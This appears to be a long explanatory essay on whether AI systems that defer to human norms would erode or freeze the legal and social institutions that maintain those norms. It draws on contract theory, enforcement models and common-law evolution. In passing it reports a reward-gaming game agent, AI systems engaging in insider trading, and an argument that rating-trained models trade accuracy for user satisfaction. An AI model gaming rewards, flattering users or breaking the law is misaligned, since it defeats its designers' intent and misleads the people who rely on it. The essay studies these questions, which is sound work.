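# Would AI deference to human norms erode or freeze the institutions it relies on?

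## What does it mean for an AI system to defer to human norms?

Norm deference is a proposed policy for artificial intelligence (AI) systems in situations their instructions do not cover. A system that follows it decides what it may do based on the norms of the community where it operates, rather than its own view of what is right. A norm is a shared standard that people expect others to enforce through disapproval or punishment. It can be formal, like a statute, or informal, like the custom of waiting in line. Researchers in computer science, economics and law have proposed several versions of the policy, largely because nobody can specify in advance everything an AI system should do or avoid. But norms need upkeep, which people provide by judging each other's conduct, disputing those judgments and enforcing them. They do this through normative institutions, which range from gossip and custom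 to courts and legislatures. If AI systems come to handle much of everyday conduct and judgment, it is unclear what will happen to the institutions that maintain the norms they follow.

A large retailer might use an AI agent, meaning a system that acts on general instructions for long stretches without supervision, to choose among thousands of suppliers. The retailer has told the agent to weigh price, quality and each supplier's record on deliveries and warranties. A local elected official then sends the agent a message urging the retailer to stop buying from a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. The agent's instructions don't cover political requests. The supplier's prices are good, but a rival's are nearly as good, and an annoyed official could make trouble over permits. A human buyer would have some sense of what to do, based on the law, what customers would think if the story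 came out, and what others in the trade would say. Her judgment would also depend on the facts. If the official had complained of unfair labor practices, she would want to know whether a court had found any or whether the complaint was only an allegation.

### Why instructions run out

Better instructions would not have closed this gap for good. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why by comparing the objectives that designers give AI systems with the contracts that people make with each other. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, the designer specifies a reward function, which assigns a value to every action in every situation, and the system learns to act in ways that score well. Economists call the human equivalent a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes what the hired party receives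 for each action in each state of the world. Such a contract would perfectly align the hired party's incentives with the employer's aims, but economists and legal scholars have accepted for decades that people can hardly ever write one.

Drafters leave gaps in contracts for fairly mundane reasons. They fail to think of every circumstance, or decide that a clause would cost more than it is worth, or leave out a clause because no court could verify the facts it depends on. Other gaps are deliberate, because parties who expect to know more later may plan to renegotiate or to leave the point to a judge. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find that AI designers leave gaps for similar reasons. Designers overlook side effects, economize on engineering, have goals that no known technique can teach, and release systems whose rewards they expect to revise. (The analogy is looser for gaps that parties leave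 for bargaining advantage, since designers don't negotiate rewards with the system.) OpenAI, for instance, once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle the targets that earned points without ever finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

A gap in the instructions can do harm even when the rest of them are sound. The same paper borrows a result from the economists Holmström and Milgrom about workers who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Strong rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the others, which is one reason to pay teachers a fixed salary rather than by their students' test scores. The purchasing agent is in much the same position. Price and delivery times are easier to score than a reputation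 for not bowing to politicians, so an agent that pushes hard on price and delivery will give up that reputation for small gains.

People still hire each other every day under incomplete contracts, because the written terms are not the whole contract. If a seller agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200, both sides understand that the buyer doesn't have to pay for rotten peas. Similarly, suppose a worker is hired to carry boxes across a room for a fee per box, and a vase later appears in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she expects that breaking it would mean paying for it, losing her job, getting a bad reputation, or feeling ashamed. Law and custom have supplied what lawyers call an implied term. A robot rewarded only for the number of boxes it carries has no such term, so it will knock over the vase.

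Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that installing the missing norms is as hopeless as writing the complete contract, because the right answer about the vase depends on the setting. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, unless the patients hold it sacred and believe that breaking it will anger the gods. They argue that designers should instead build systems that can work out what a given community would judge wrongful and that tend to treat that judgment as a penalty. Fines and lost friendships are hard to apply to a machine, so the designer would have to build the penalty in directly, as a rough counterpart to the guilt and shame that people acquire in childhood.

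Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield offer this as a conjecture about agents that learn from a reward function and know little else. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, argue that this picture is outdated. A language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing already contains the information that a stray candy wrapper is probably trash and a stray cellphone probably belongs to somebody. One can tell it to clean the room as a human janitor would.

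That solves much of the problem with the vase, but less of the problem with the supplier. A purchasing agent could have read everything ever written about patronage and supply contracts and still face an open question, because people in the town may disagree about whether a business should oblige an official, or may never have had to decide. When the box carrier cannot tell on her own what the community would say, she and her employer can turn to lawyers and courts. An agent that fills the gaps in its instructions from outside norms therefore depends, in the harder cases, on people who are still deciding what those norms require.

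### Obeying the law, predicting sanctions, fitting the context

Proposals for norm deference differ in what they say an AI system should consult. The narrowest answer is the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on this approach. In the simplest version, an AI system follows the laws that would bind a human in its place, whether or not those laws apply to machines. For example, it doesn't make fraudulent claims in an advertisement or put pirated material on a website. A further proposal, which the survey credits to O'Keefe and colleagues' (2025) work on law-following AI, is to amend the law so that it imposes duties on AI systems themselves. The survey also covers two looser uses of law: applying judges' methods of interpretation to vague instructions, and borrowing legal structures, such as the limits that agency law puts on what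 an employee may do in an employer's name.

The main attraction of law is that citizens in a working democracy can watch it being made and take part, which they mostly cannot do when a company decides how its model should behave. Law is also far more detailed than any company's rulebook, since courts have had to apply it to real disputes. Current systems do not reliably comply with it. Kolt and colleagues observe that developers do not generally design them to do so, and that some systems have engaged in insider trading. Still, they describe legal compliance as only a "lower bound" for safe and ethical behavior. Law leaves much of life unregulated. For example, it may well allow a private retailer to drop any supplier, for a bad reason or for none. A law-following agent would then learn that keeping and dropping the supplier are both lawful, which does not help it choose.

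Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would have the agent look further, to what the relevant community would punish, formally or informally. The agent would need to predict whether customers would complain, or whether other suppliers would grow wary of a retailer that drops its partners on a politician's word. Gillian Hadfield has since called the underlying ability normative competence, which means working out what a community permits and punishes in an unfamiliar or changing setting. This differs from learning what individuals prefer. The retailer's own manager might prefer to please the official while knowing that the trade would think less of the company for it. The approach assumes that norms are patterns of behavior that hold because enough people punish the same things.

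The supplier case shows where this version needs care. The most likely punishment comes from the official, so an agent that only predicted punishment would foresee trouble over permits and drop the supplier. That would be submission to power, even if no norm were involved. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield avoid this by attaching the penalty to acts that a community would judge wrongful. But this distinction is easier to state than to teach. An observer can see that someone harmed someone else, but needs some understanding of the community to tell whether the harm was a penalty under a shared standard or retaliation.

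Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, want AI systems to track what is appropriate, which varies with role and setting. Swearing may be fine for a comedy-writing assistant but not for a kindergarten tutor. Some norms are explicit, meaning that people can state them as rules, such as laws. Others are implicit, such as how far to stand from a stranger in conversation. Nobody can give the exact distance, yet people notice at once when someone gets it wrong. Leibo and colleagues think a single standard for all settings would please no one, so they favor many different systems that communities of users can customize. In the supplier's case, this suggests the answer might depend on whether the agent buys for a family shop or a public hospital.

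The larger disagreement is about what holds a society together. According to Leibo and colleagues, much of the alignment literature (the research on making AI systems do what people intend) assumes that people share some hidden goal for AI to discover and serve. They reject this idea, arguing that people disagree about fundamental things and live together anyway because they have ways of resolving or containing conflict, from rules of politeness to legislatures. On this view, the health of those mechanisms matters most. Protecting them takes more than appropriate behavior, because an AI system could behave appropriately on every occasion and still weaken them over time. Leibo and colleagues also acknowledge that appropriate does not mean good. They cite evidence that thankless tasks at work fall more often on women, and they note that people once thought slavery appropriate. Any form of deference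 to norms has some of this problem, as well as the problem of unjust laws.

### The content of a norm and the procedure for changing it

All of these versions leave open whether the agent defers to a norm's current content or to the procedure by which people can change it. Suppose the retailers' trade association has adopted a rule that members' purchasing agents must disregard political pressure. The content is that rule as it stands today, and the procedure is whatever could replace it, such as a vote of the members, a court ruling, or a new city ordinance.

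Legal systems make this distinction explicit. Alongside the rules that govern conduct, they contain what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called secondary rules, which govern how the other rules arise and change. Kolt and colleagues count this as an advantage of tying AI systems to law. When a legislature amends a statute or a court reinterprets it, the standard that the AI system should meet changes too, without anyone at the company having to decide that it should, although they acknowledge that someone has to update the legal databases and compliance tests. The arrangement works well as long as somebody keeps amending and reinterpreting the law, but nothing in it ensures that anybody will.

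An agent could follow the version of the association's rule that was current when its developer trained it, look up the latest version each time, or treat the procedure for changing the rule as binding. In the third case, it would accept changes only when they came by a recognized route, and it would leave people room to seek them. An official who wants retailers to shun a supplier can propose an ordinance and defend it in public. A private message to a purchasing agent bypasses that process, so an agent that defers to procedure has a reason to give the message no weight, even if no existing rule mentions officials.

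Custom is harder, because it has no separate procedure for changing it. Leibo and colleagues hold that no individual acting alone can change what counts as appropriate among strangers, though deliberate collective action can. People change a custom by breaking it, by tolerating others who break it, and eventually by scolding those who still insist on it. The same everyday conduct and reactions make up the custom itself, so an agent cannot consult the procedure from the outside as it might look up a statute. If AI agents come to account for a large share of the buying, selling and complaining in some line of business, they become part of how its customs change or fail to change, whether or not anyone planned it.

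### What developers' guidelines contain

AI companies already include law in the guidelines they publish for their models. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) introduces its "red-line principles" by stating that human safety and human rights are paramount to the company's mission. An earlier edition, summarized by the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, listed "Comply with applicable laws" among the platform rules, which outrank instructions from the businesses that build products on the model and from the people who use it. OpenAI calls this ranking the chain of command.

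The guidelines also have gaps. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that the Spec's preamble should help resolve any ambiguity about how to apply the rest. The company thus looks within its own text for help, whereas the implied terms of a human contract come from outside the contract. In the same document, OpenAI makes a promise that bears on public debate. It will never use system messages (standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's request) to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

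Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at first borrowed more openly from outside texts. Its 2023 constitution for Claude included principles based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, though Kolt and colleagues report that the 2026 revision does not incorporate such texts. They criticize both companies less for particular clauses than for who writes them. Company staff mostly draft the rules, with little public input, and a principle such as "uphold fairness" comes with only a few short scenarios to explain it. A purchasing agent built on such a model would have clear grounds to refuse a bribe, but probably much less guidance on how to handle a politician's grudge.

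### Erosion, ossification and displacement

Three terms describe what might go wrong. Erosion occurs when an institution loses the participation, skill or authority it needs to work. Ossification occurs when a norm loses the capacity to change as circumstances or people's considered views change. Displacement occurs when AI systems take over judging and enforcing that people used to do. Displacement is one cause of erosion, but there are others. For example, a court whose judges take bribes will lose its authority even if AI is not involved.

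Deference to human norms raises three worries. First, norms might stop changing, because agents that almost never break them would remove much of the contestation (open challenge by argument, lawsuit, protest, vote or deliberate breach) through which people revise them. Second, people who leave the judging to AI systems might lose both practice at it and the standing to do it. Third, AI systems might alter the norms they are supposed to read, as people adjust to the systems' behavior and the systems then learn from those people. Advocates of deference have raised some of these worries themselves. Kolt and colleagues, for example, warn that AI systems that never resist the law or contest an entrenched reading of it could create harder problems than they solve, and that systems that help draft laws may in effect end up writing the rules that govern them.

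An institution can erode while its norms ossify, because erosion and ossification are losses of different things. Among people, one often happens without the other. If members stop attending the trade association's meetings and stop scolding those who ignore its rule, buyers gradually stop following the rule. The institution decays, and conduct changes with it. Conversely, a busy court with capable judges may be unable to depart from an old precedent.

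AI agents that follow the rule from a stored text would comply with it whether or not people still took part in maintaining it. They would go on disregarding officials while the meetings emptied and the buyers who once handled such requests retired. Nobody would notice the decay, because its usual symptom, people ignoring the rule, would be missing. Suppose another official then writes, this time with good evidence that a supplier's warehouse is unsafe, and the agents disregard that message too. The rule now needs an exception, which the association still has the formal power to make. But few of its members have thought about the question in years, and the agents will keep to the old wording until the association changes it.

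## Why do norms depend on people who enforce them?

A retailer who breaks his trade's rule against doing favors for politicians loses something only if customers, suppliers and others react, most of whom he did not harm. Researchers call their reaction third-party punishment, meaning a penalty that someone other than the victim imposes on a rule-breaker. It can be as slight as a disapproving remark. The punisher usually loses something too. A supplier who drops a customer, for example, loses the sales. The puzzle is why self-interested people punish at all, and how so many of them manage to punish the same acts.

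### Two buyers and a seller

In *What is Law?* (2012), the law and economics scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast address both puzzles with a small model. It has no police, no courts that can enforce their judgments, and no natural concern for other people. Two buyers deal separately with the same seller, period after period, and pay in advance. Now and then the seller gets a chance to cut a corner with one of them, for example by switching to a cheaper delivery service, which may make the goods worthless to that buyer. A buyer can respond only by refusing to buy in the next period.

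One buyer's refusal to deal with a seller who cheated her may not be enough to deter him. Suppose a seller has two buyers, each paying 10 per period, and proper performance costs him 6 per sale, so he earns 4 on each honest sale. Cheating one buyer saves him the 6. If only that buyer stays away for a period, he loses 4 and still comes out ahead. If both stay away, he loses 8, which is more than he gained by cheating. Deterrence therefore requires each buyer to punish the seller even when he cheated only the other.

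The buyers first have to agree on what counts as a wrong. Hadfield and Weingast assume that the buyers judge differently and can't observe each other's reasoning. A factory owner with no spare stock may treat a delivery two days late as a disaster, while one with a full warehouse hardly notices. If each buyer boycotted according to her own standard, the seller couldn't predict what would set off a boycott, and the other buyer wouldn't know when to join in. They therefore need a shared classification of acts as wrongful or acceptable. Hadfield and Weingast call whatever supplies it a classification institution, which needs no power to enforce anything. Examples include village elders, a merchants' guild and the US Supreme Court.

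The buyers also need a reason to accept the loss from a boycott. Suppose the goods are worth 15 to a buyer and the seller, if nothing deters him, cheats her in one period out of five. Buying still earns her 2 per period on average, so she loses 2 by boycotting, and the boycott can't undo past cheating. The boycott is worthwhile because it shows the others that she still finds the shared classification worth supporting, which they can't observe directly. If she keeps buying, the seller and the other buyer both infer that she has stopped supporting it. The other buyer then stops boycotting too, and the seller cheats freely from then on. If the classification condemns half of the corner-cutting that she minds, deterrence saves her 1.5 per period on average, which makes up for the boycott within two periods.

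The result is an equilibrium, a pattern of behavior that nobody gains by abandoning alone. It holds only if the classification agrees with each buyer's own judgment often enough, and if each buyer thinks the other is likely to join a boycott. A buyer will tolerate more disagreement with the classification if the seller would otherwise cheat her often, or if she cares a lot about future periods. When the pattern works, the seller rarely cheats and the buyers rarely boycott. An outside observer would see little punishment, even though compliance depends on everyone expecting it.

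Hadfield and Weingast prove that such an order is possible, but don't explain how one gets started. Their version is also more fragile than most real communities, because a single missed boycott ends it for good. Some behavioral economists think instead that people punish out of anger, and some evolutionary theorists think punishing survives because groups also punish members who don't punish. These explanations can all be partly true, but they have different implications for how people would behave once punishing stopped working.

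### What a classification institution needs

Hadfield and Weingast's later article, *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (2014), derives the attributes the institution must have from the reasoning of a buyer who is deciding whether to boycott a seller. She has to know how the institution classifies what the seller did, so its classifications must be public. She also has to expect the other buyer to reach the same answer, so the classifications must be clear and free of contradictions. Since some ambiguity always remains, somebody must have the authority to settle it, as an official called the Law Speaker did in medieval Iceland. The classifications must also be stable, because she gives up profit now for deterrence later and has no reason to do so if they might be reversed next year.

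Generality is needed for a different reason. Nobody can list every dispute in advance, and the buyer may be the only person who can foresee the kind she will have. She must be able to work out from existing rules or past rulings how her own unusual case would be decided. She can do that only if future rulings follow from those same rules and past rulings, regardless of who is judging. And because her case may depend on facts that only she knows, she needs an open process in which she can present evidence and argue for her reading. Legal philosophers, notably Lon Fuller, had already listed many of these features as marks of the rule of law. Hadfield and Weingast reach a similar list without assuming that anyone values fairness for its own sake. An institution without these features would have trouble getting people to punish together.

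Some early evidence suggests that process matters. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* interview, Hadfield describes fieldwork among the Turkana of Kenya, whose elders settle disputes under established rules. Her team asked people whether they would help someone collect three goats that the elders had awarded him as compensation for a theft. People said they would feel less obliged to help if the elders had skipped the required step of announcing the meeting in all the villages. The team was still analyzing the data at the time of the interview, and what people say about an imagined case may differ from what they would do. Still, the answers fit the theory, since the two versions differed only in procedure.

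The model also implies that the institution has to satisfy everyone whose help is needed to punish and deter cheating, but nobody else. Suppose the seller's customers include a peasant and two members of an elite, and the elite members can deter him by themselves. A classification that condemns cheating the elite but permits cheating the peasant could be stable, because enforcement doesn't depend on the peasant.

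### Officials also depend on cooperation

Even in states with police and prisons, laws depend on people willing to enforce them, the economist Kaushik Basu argues in *The republic of beliefs*. Standard economic analysis of law treats penalties for breaking a rule as automatic, whereas Basu treats politicians, judges and bureaucrats as people with interests of their own. A statute against bribery does nothing if the police officer expects her colleagues to take bribes and her superiors to look away. According to Kelley (2018), Basu holds that a new law works by changing what people expect each other to do, not by changing the underlying game they are playing.

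Robert Sugden, another economist, even describes law enforcement as a social convention and respect for law as a social norm. He and Basu can accept that prisons deter people while arguing that the law still depends on someone to make the arrest, someone to convict, and a government that obeys the court when it loses. Each decides partly by guessing what the others will do, and so do private firms. When a politician with no legal authority tells retailers to drop a supplier, his success depends largely on whether each retailer expects the others to give in.

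### Rules from the inside

Hadfield and Weingast explain why people comply with rules but say little about how a rule looks to those who live under it, which H. L. A. Hart thought essential. Everyone in a town may go to the cinema on Saturdays, but if nobody criticizes those who stay home, the town has a habit rather than a rule. A rule exists where enough people treat it as a standard, criticize those who depart from it, and accept such criticism as justified when they do so themselves. Hart called this attitude the internal point of view. He contrasted it with the position of an observer who can predict from past behavior that cars will stop at red lights but doesn't regard the light as a reason to stop.

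An AI agent that only predicts what a community will punish is in the observer's position. Hart thought a legal system could exist even if only its officials took the internal point of view and everyone else merely obeyed, although he warned that such a society would be like a flock of sheep and might end badly. Custom has no officials, so if the people who live by a custom stop criticizing breaches, they have at most a habit left.

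According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, people follow a social norm if they expect enough others to follow it and also expect those others to demand it of them. AI agents that obey every norm would help maintain the expectation that others will comply. They would do little to maintain the expectation that others demand compliance, because people learn this mainly from how others react when somebody breaks the norm.

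### What happens when the punishers are replaced

Suppose a seller can gain 10 by ignoring a court judgment that he owes money to a small creditor. He has 100 trading partners, and each one who then refuses to deal with him costs him 0.2. If all of them refuse, he loses 20. Ignoring the judgment leaves him worse off if more than 50 refuse.

Now 60 of the partners hand their purchasing to AI agents. The agents obey the norm themselves, paying every judgment against their employers, but they choose trading partners by price and quality and never punish sellers who ignore the court. At most 40 partners will now refuse to deal with the seller, which costs him at most 8, so he comes out at least 2 ahead by ignoring the court, even though nobody's opinion of people who do so has changed.

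Fewer replacements are needed before deterrence fails if enforcement was already patchy. Suppose only 70 of the original 100 partners would have refused. Replacing 29 of the 100 at random would leave about 50 willing to punish, which is roughly the point where deterrence fails.

What happens next depends on why people punish. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, the remaining 40 would have no reason to continue a boycott that no longer deters anyone, so they would stop, and the seller's loss would fall from 8 to nothing. If people punish out of anger, many of the 40 might continue for years. The seller would still profit, but the norm would partly survive and could recover if conditions changed.

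These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out some things that would help. An agent looking after its employer's money has a selfish reason to avoid a seller who doesn't pay his debts, because its employer might be next. Norms that protect trading partners from each other would therefore hold up better than norms that protect outsiders, such as the seller's workers or neighbors. The creditor may also be able to get the court to seize the seller's assets, though that takes time and money. And if the sellers are also AI agents that obey norms, there may be few breaches to punish. The danger is greatest when some sellers are people, or agents that people have told to cut corners, and most of those who could punish them have been replaced.

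### How people can tell whether anyone still enforces the rules

A trader who wants to know whether his partners would enforce an important rule can't just wait for someone to break it, because that may not happen for a long time. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, suggest that people learn much of this from rules that don't seem to matter. They call a rule important if one person's compliance directly benefits someone else, as with speed limits, and silly if it doesn't, as with many dress codes. People who follow a silly rule may still care about it deeply.

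Ethnographers report that men among the Awá, a group of hunter-gatherers in Brazil, spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. On nine foraging trips, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine. They use dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke, neither of which seems to improve the arrows' flight. One man who made very long arrows with bright feathers was mocked and did not socialize with the rest of the village. Anyone who watched how the others treated him would learn that the group notices and responds to violations.

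Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea by simulating 1,000 groups of 100 agents. In each interaction, two members of a group, a potential victim and a bystander, meet an outsider who is tempted to break a rule. Some members always punish as bystanders and lose a small amount each time to signal it, while the rest never punish. The outsider obeys if the bystander is a punisher and breaks the rule otherwise. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if he doesn't. Under a silly rule, the victim neither gains nor loses in either case. Members don't know how many punishers their group contains, but they revise their estimates as they go and can leave for good at any time. Ignoring the losses from signaling, staying is worthwhile only if more than half of the members punish.

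In some groups, silly rules governed nine interactions out of ten. These interactions were in addition to the important ones, so members had more chances to see who would punish violations. The extra information was useless where 60% of members were punishers and everyone was already fairly sure of this. Silly rules then only added a burden, and as the burden of signaling grew, groups with many silly rules shrank and collapsed more often.

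The results changed when the researchers made members unsure how many punishers there were. With the true share of punishers still at 60% and signaling little burden, about 75% of the groups with the largest number of silly rules survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members left. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before stabilizing. The researchers then cut the true share to 40%, which meant that membership left people worse off. Groups with many silly rules broke up quickly, while the others lasted longer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count this as an advantage too, because members found out sooner that their rules no longer protected them.

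The simulation contained no agents standing for AI systems, but its results suggest how such agents might affect a group. If 60% of a group's members punish, and AI agents that never punish replace one member in three at random, the share of punishers falls to 40%. The simulated groups fell apart at that level. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise a related question about self-driving cars. If many machines ignore a community's silly rules, people may lose much of the evidence they use to judge whether the important rules still have support. People can presumably tell which behavior comes from machines and might discount it, but they would then have fewer human reactions to judge from. That is better than being misled, but they would still know less than before.

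### Should AI agents punish too?

One remedy is to have AI agents punish violators too. Researchers who build on the model, including Hadfield, want AI agents to refuse to do business with firms that flout the law, as a conscientious human buyer might. If all 60 agents in the example refused to deal with the seller who ignored the court, his loss would return to 20. Eleven agents would be enough if the 40 people also refused, since 51 refusals would cost him 10.2.

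These researchers formally define what such agents would need. They describe a community by a classification *C*, which labels each action in each situation as permissible or not, and a sanctioning scheme *σ*, which specifies how members respond to violations they see. An outside agent knows neither, so it starts with beliefs about what kind of community this might be and updates them as it observes people's reactions. The agent is normatively competent to within a margin *ε* if, on average across the communities it might face, it does at most *ε* worse than an agent that knew the rules and sanctions from the start. The margin can't shrink to zero when the agent can discover a rule only by breaking it and suffering the consequences.

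An agent could be highly competent in this sense and still break rules whenever nobody was looking. Normative compliance is meant to rule that out. Its measure, sanction regret, is the number of punishable acts an agent commits beyond what the community's equilibrium would involve, with later acts counting for less. Violations count even if nobody punishes them.

Neither definition automatically requires an agent to punish others. The 60 agents in the example would have no sanction regret unless the community classified continuing to trade with the seller as a violation in itself. Some communities do, but people often don't blame a shopper for buying from a firm that underpays its staff. The remedy therefore depends on an additional norm about what bystanders owe, and an agent would have to find out whether that norm exists where it operates.

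Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, would reject the remedy on more basic grounds. The preprint concerns language models trained with a reward based on human ratings, which compresses everything the raters care about into a single score. Sarma argues that such a model will give up accuracy worth 100 points for user satisfaction worth 101. To hold a norm, in Sarma's view, a system must rule out certain acts whatever the gain, and must be able to stop when it is about to commit one. Sarma concludes that these models have "zero normative authority", so people should never defer to their judgments as they would to a colleague's.

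The conclusion may not follow from how developers train the models. Sarma considers the objection that people are also products of optimization, and replies that evolution built human mechanisms that follow their own logic rather than calculating reproductive success. The same might be true of a trained model, which ordinarily doesn't use the training score when it writes an answer. Sarma also grants that no outside observation could conclusively show that a system has the required capacity to stop, which makes the claim hard to test. Sarma leaves open whether systems that combine optimization with other components could have this capacity.

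Even if Sarma is right, the seller loses 0.2 whenever an AI agent refuses to trade with him. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers are self-interested maximizers with no inner commitment to any rule, and their boycotts deter him anyway. Sarma's argument is a bigger problem on Hart's account, where a rule needs people who regard it as a standard. It also matters in unclear cases, when someone has to decide whether the seller did anything wrong.

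An agent that treated accusations on social media like a court's verdict could punish an innocent firm. People make this mistake too, but they don't all make it at once. Suppose a punisher wrongly condemns an innocent seller one time in ten. If 60 people judge him independently, about six will refuse to trade with him, and he loses 1.2. If 60 agents run on the same model and share its errors, there is a one-in-ten chance that they all refuse at once and he loses 12, which is more than a guilty seller would gain by ignoring the court.

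Automatic punishment would also convey less than human punishment does. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a buyer who joins a boycott shows that she still supports the classification, because she chooses to take a loss. That still holds when a retailer decides that its agent should join a boycott, but if the agent joins because of its developer's default setting, the boycott mostly shows the developer's view. The developer could also cut people off from much of the market without having to persuade anyone that they deserved it.

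Automatic enforcement worsens the problem of whose interests the institution must protect. If sixty agents automatically boycotted anyone the institution condemned, the boycott would cost a seller 12, which is enough to deter him without any help from the 40 remaining people. The rules would still be enforced if those people withdrew their support, so the institution could ignore their interests, just as it could ignore the peasant's because it didn't need his help to punish anyone.

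## Could near-perfect compliance by AI agents stop norms from changing?

Even AI agents that never punish anyone could affect norms just by obeying them. When a carrier breaks a delivery rule, somebody may sue, which lets a judge reconsider the rule. When a guest ignores a custom, the other guests see that they could ignore it too. If AI agents handle most of this conduct and almost never break a norm, many of these opportunities for change will disappear. How much that matters depends on how often norms change because someone breaks them, and on whether people have other ways to change them.

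### How lawsuits replace bad rules

Economists have studied the legal side of this mostly through the common law, the rules that judges in countries such as the US and the UK build up case by case. In the 1970s the legal scholar Richard Posner argued that these rules tend to be efficient, meaning roughly that they maximize the total benefit to the people they affect, regardless of who receives it. He attributed this to judges caring about efficiency. Many economists wanted an explanation that didn't depend on judges' preferences, and in 1977 Paul Rubin and George Priest each proposed one based on the choices of the people who go to court.

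Rubin's version, in *Judge Made Law* (1998), starts from the fact that parties settle most disputes and that only litigated disputes can change the law. Suppose a shipper claims 100 from a carrier under a rule that makes carriers pay for spoiled goods. A trial would cost each side 10, and there is a 10% chance that the court would throw the rule out. The shipper can expect 80 from a trial after costs, and the carrier can expect to lose 100, so any settlement between those figures would leave both better off than a trial.

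But the carrier and shipper may also care about similar disputes they may later have with other parties. If the rule only moves money from carriers to shippers, ending it might save this carrier 500 in future and cost this shipper 500. With a 10% chance of that, each has 50 at stake, so the shipper would now accept as little as 30, the carrier would pay up to 50, and they still settle. If the rule is wasteful, ending it might save the carrier 500 but cost the shipper only 100. The shipper then wants at least 70, the carrier offers at most 50, and the case goes to trial.

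In Priest's version, inefficient rules impose larger losses, so more is at stake in each dispute and more disputes reach a judge, even if the parties have no interest in future disputes. Judges don't need to know which rules are bad in either version, because even if they decided at random, they would see bad rules more often and so overturn them more often.

Other economists soon found problems. Landes and Posner pointed out that a lawsuit can strengthen a precedent as well as weaken it, which gives the carrier a reason to avoid a lawsuit. Jack Hirshleifer argued that the law would come to favor whichever side could more easily organize and pay for litigation, whether or not that side wanted an efficient rule. Rubin largely accepts this, and concluded two decades later that the models failed to explain why the common law would be efficient, perhaps because it isn't especially efficient.

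*The Evolution of a Legal Rule* (Niblett, Posner and Shleifer, 2010) traced 461 state appellate decisions from 1970 to 2005 in construction disputes involving the economic loss rule, which limits lawsuits over purely financial losses. A steady flow of cases kept the law changing throughout those years, but it developed differently in different states and did not move toward any single best rule.

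A more modest part of the theory, that judges can only decide the cases people bring them, has held up better. The carrier in the example went to trial because the rule was expensive for it. If its AI agent had bought whatever refrigeration it needed to avoid liability, no goods would have spoiled and no shipper would have had a claim. The rule would have been just as wasteful, but no court would have had a case about it.

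### A rule that lasts ten times as long

A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose people break a certain rule 10,000 times a year, ten of those breaches lead to a court challenge, and each challenge has a 2% chance of ending the rule. Ending the rule then takes 50 challenges on average, or about 5 years. Now suppose AI agents take over 90% of the conduct and never break the rule. If people keep breaking it at the same rate in the remaining 10%, there are 1,000 breaches and one challenge a year, so the rule lasts about 50 years on average. The chance that it is still in force after 20 years rises from about 2% to about 67%.

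Good rules would last longer as well. Suppose a better rule would attract only two challenges a year, so that it would last 25 years on average before the agents arrived and 250 years afterwards. If each rule replaces the other whenever it falls, the law spends one year in six under the bad rule in both cases. If the best rule never changed, compliance would therefore slow the replacement of rules without increasing the share of time spent under the bad one in the long run. But if circumstances changed and made a rule bad, it would stay in force for about 50 years rather than 5.

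These figures probably overstate the effect in one respect, because they assume that one breach in a thousand leads to a challenge both before and after the change. The people who still break the rule might be the ones who object to it most, and AI might make it cheaper for them to sue. If one in a hundred of their breaches led to a challenge, there would again be ten challenges a year.

### Exceptions that nobody asks for

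Judges more often distinguish a new case from an old one than abolish a rule outright. To distinguish a case is to accept the earlier decision but hold that some further fact makes a difference. Gennaioli and Shleifer (2006), in *The Evolution of Common Law*, treat this as the main way the common law changes. In their example, an unleashed dog bites a man. The first judge considers only how aggressive the dog was, and rules that owners of dogs above a certain level of aggressiveness are liable. A later judge can't throw out that ruling but can add location as a factor, since a gentle dog should still be on a leash in a playground and an aggressive one may not need a leash in an empty forest.

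In the model, aggressiveness and crowdedness each run from 0 to 1, with every combination equally likely. A leash is worthwhile when the two add up to at least 1. If unnecessary leashes and missing leashes are equally bad mistakes, the best rule based on aggressiveness alone sets the line at 0.5 and gives the wrong result in a quarter of situations. The best rule that also uses location makes owners of gentle dogs liable where crowdedness is above 0.75, excuses owners of aggressive dogs where it is below 0.25, and gives the wrong result in an eighth of situations.

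Judges in the model are biased toward dog owners or victims. They also dislike the extra work of changing the law, so they do so only when they strongly disagree with the current rule. Still, Gennaioli and Shleifer find that change improves the law on average, because the biases tend to cancel out while the added fact makes the rule more precise. They call this the Cardozo Theorem, after an American judge who believed that his colleagues' eccentricities balanced one another.

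All of this assumes that a case about location eventually comes up, because judges can only consider facts that someone presents to them. Suppose AI-run dog-walking services follow the first judge's rule exactly. They leash every aggressive dog, even in an empty forest, so no court hears an owner argue that the leash was pointless there. They leave gentle dogs unleashed everywhere, because the rule allows it. When a gentle dog bites a child in a playground, the parents can sue and ask the court to extend the rule.

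Near-perfect compliance would therefore make some kinds of court cases much rarer than others. Victims of lawful conduct can still sue, but an unnecessary precaution has no victim who could sue. In the model, a law that gained the playground exception but never the forest exception would get about 19% of situations wrong, down from 25% originally. Five out of six of the remaining mistakes would be unnecessary leashes. Law that developed this way would tend to get stricter over time.

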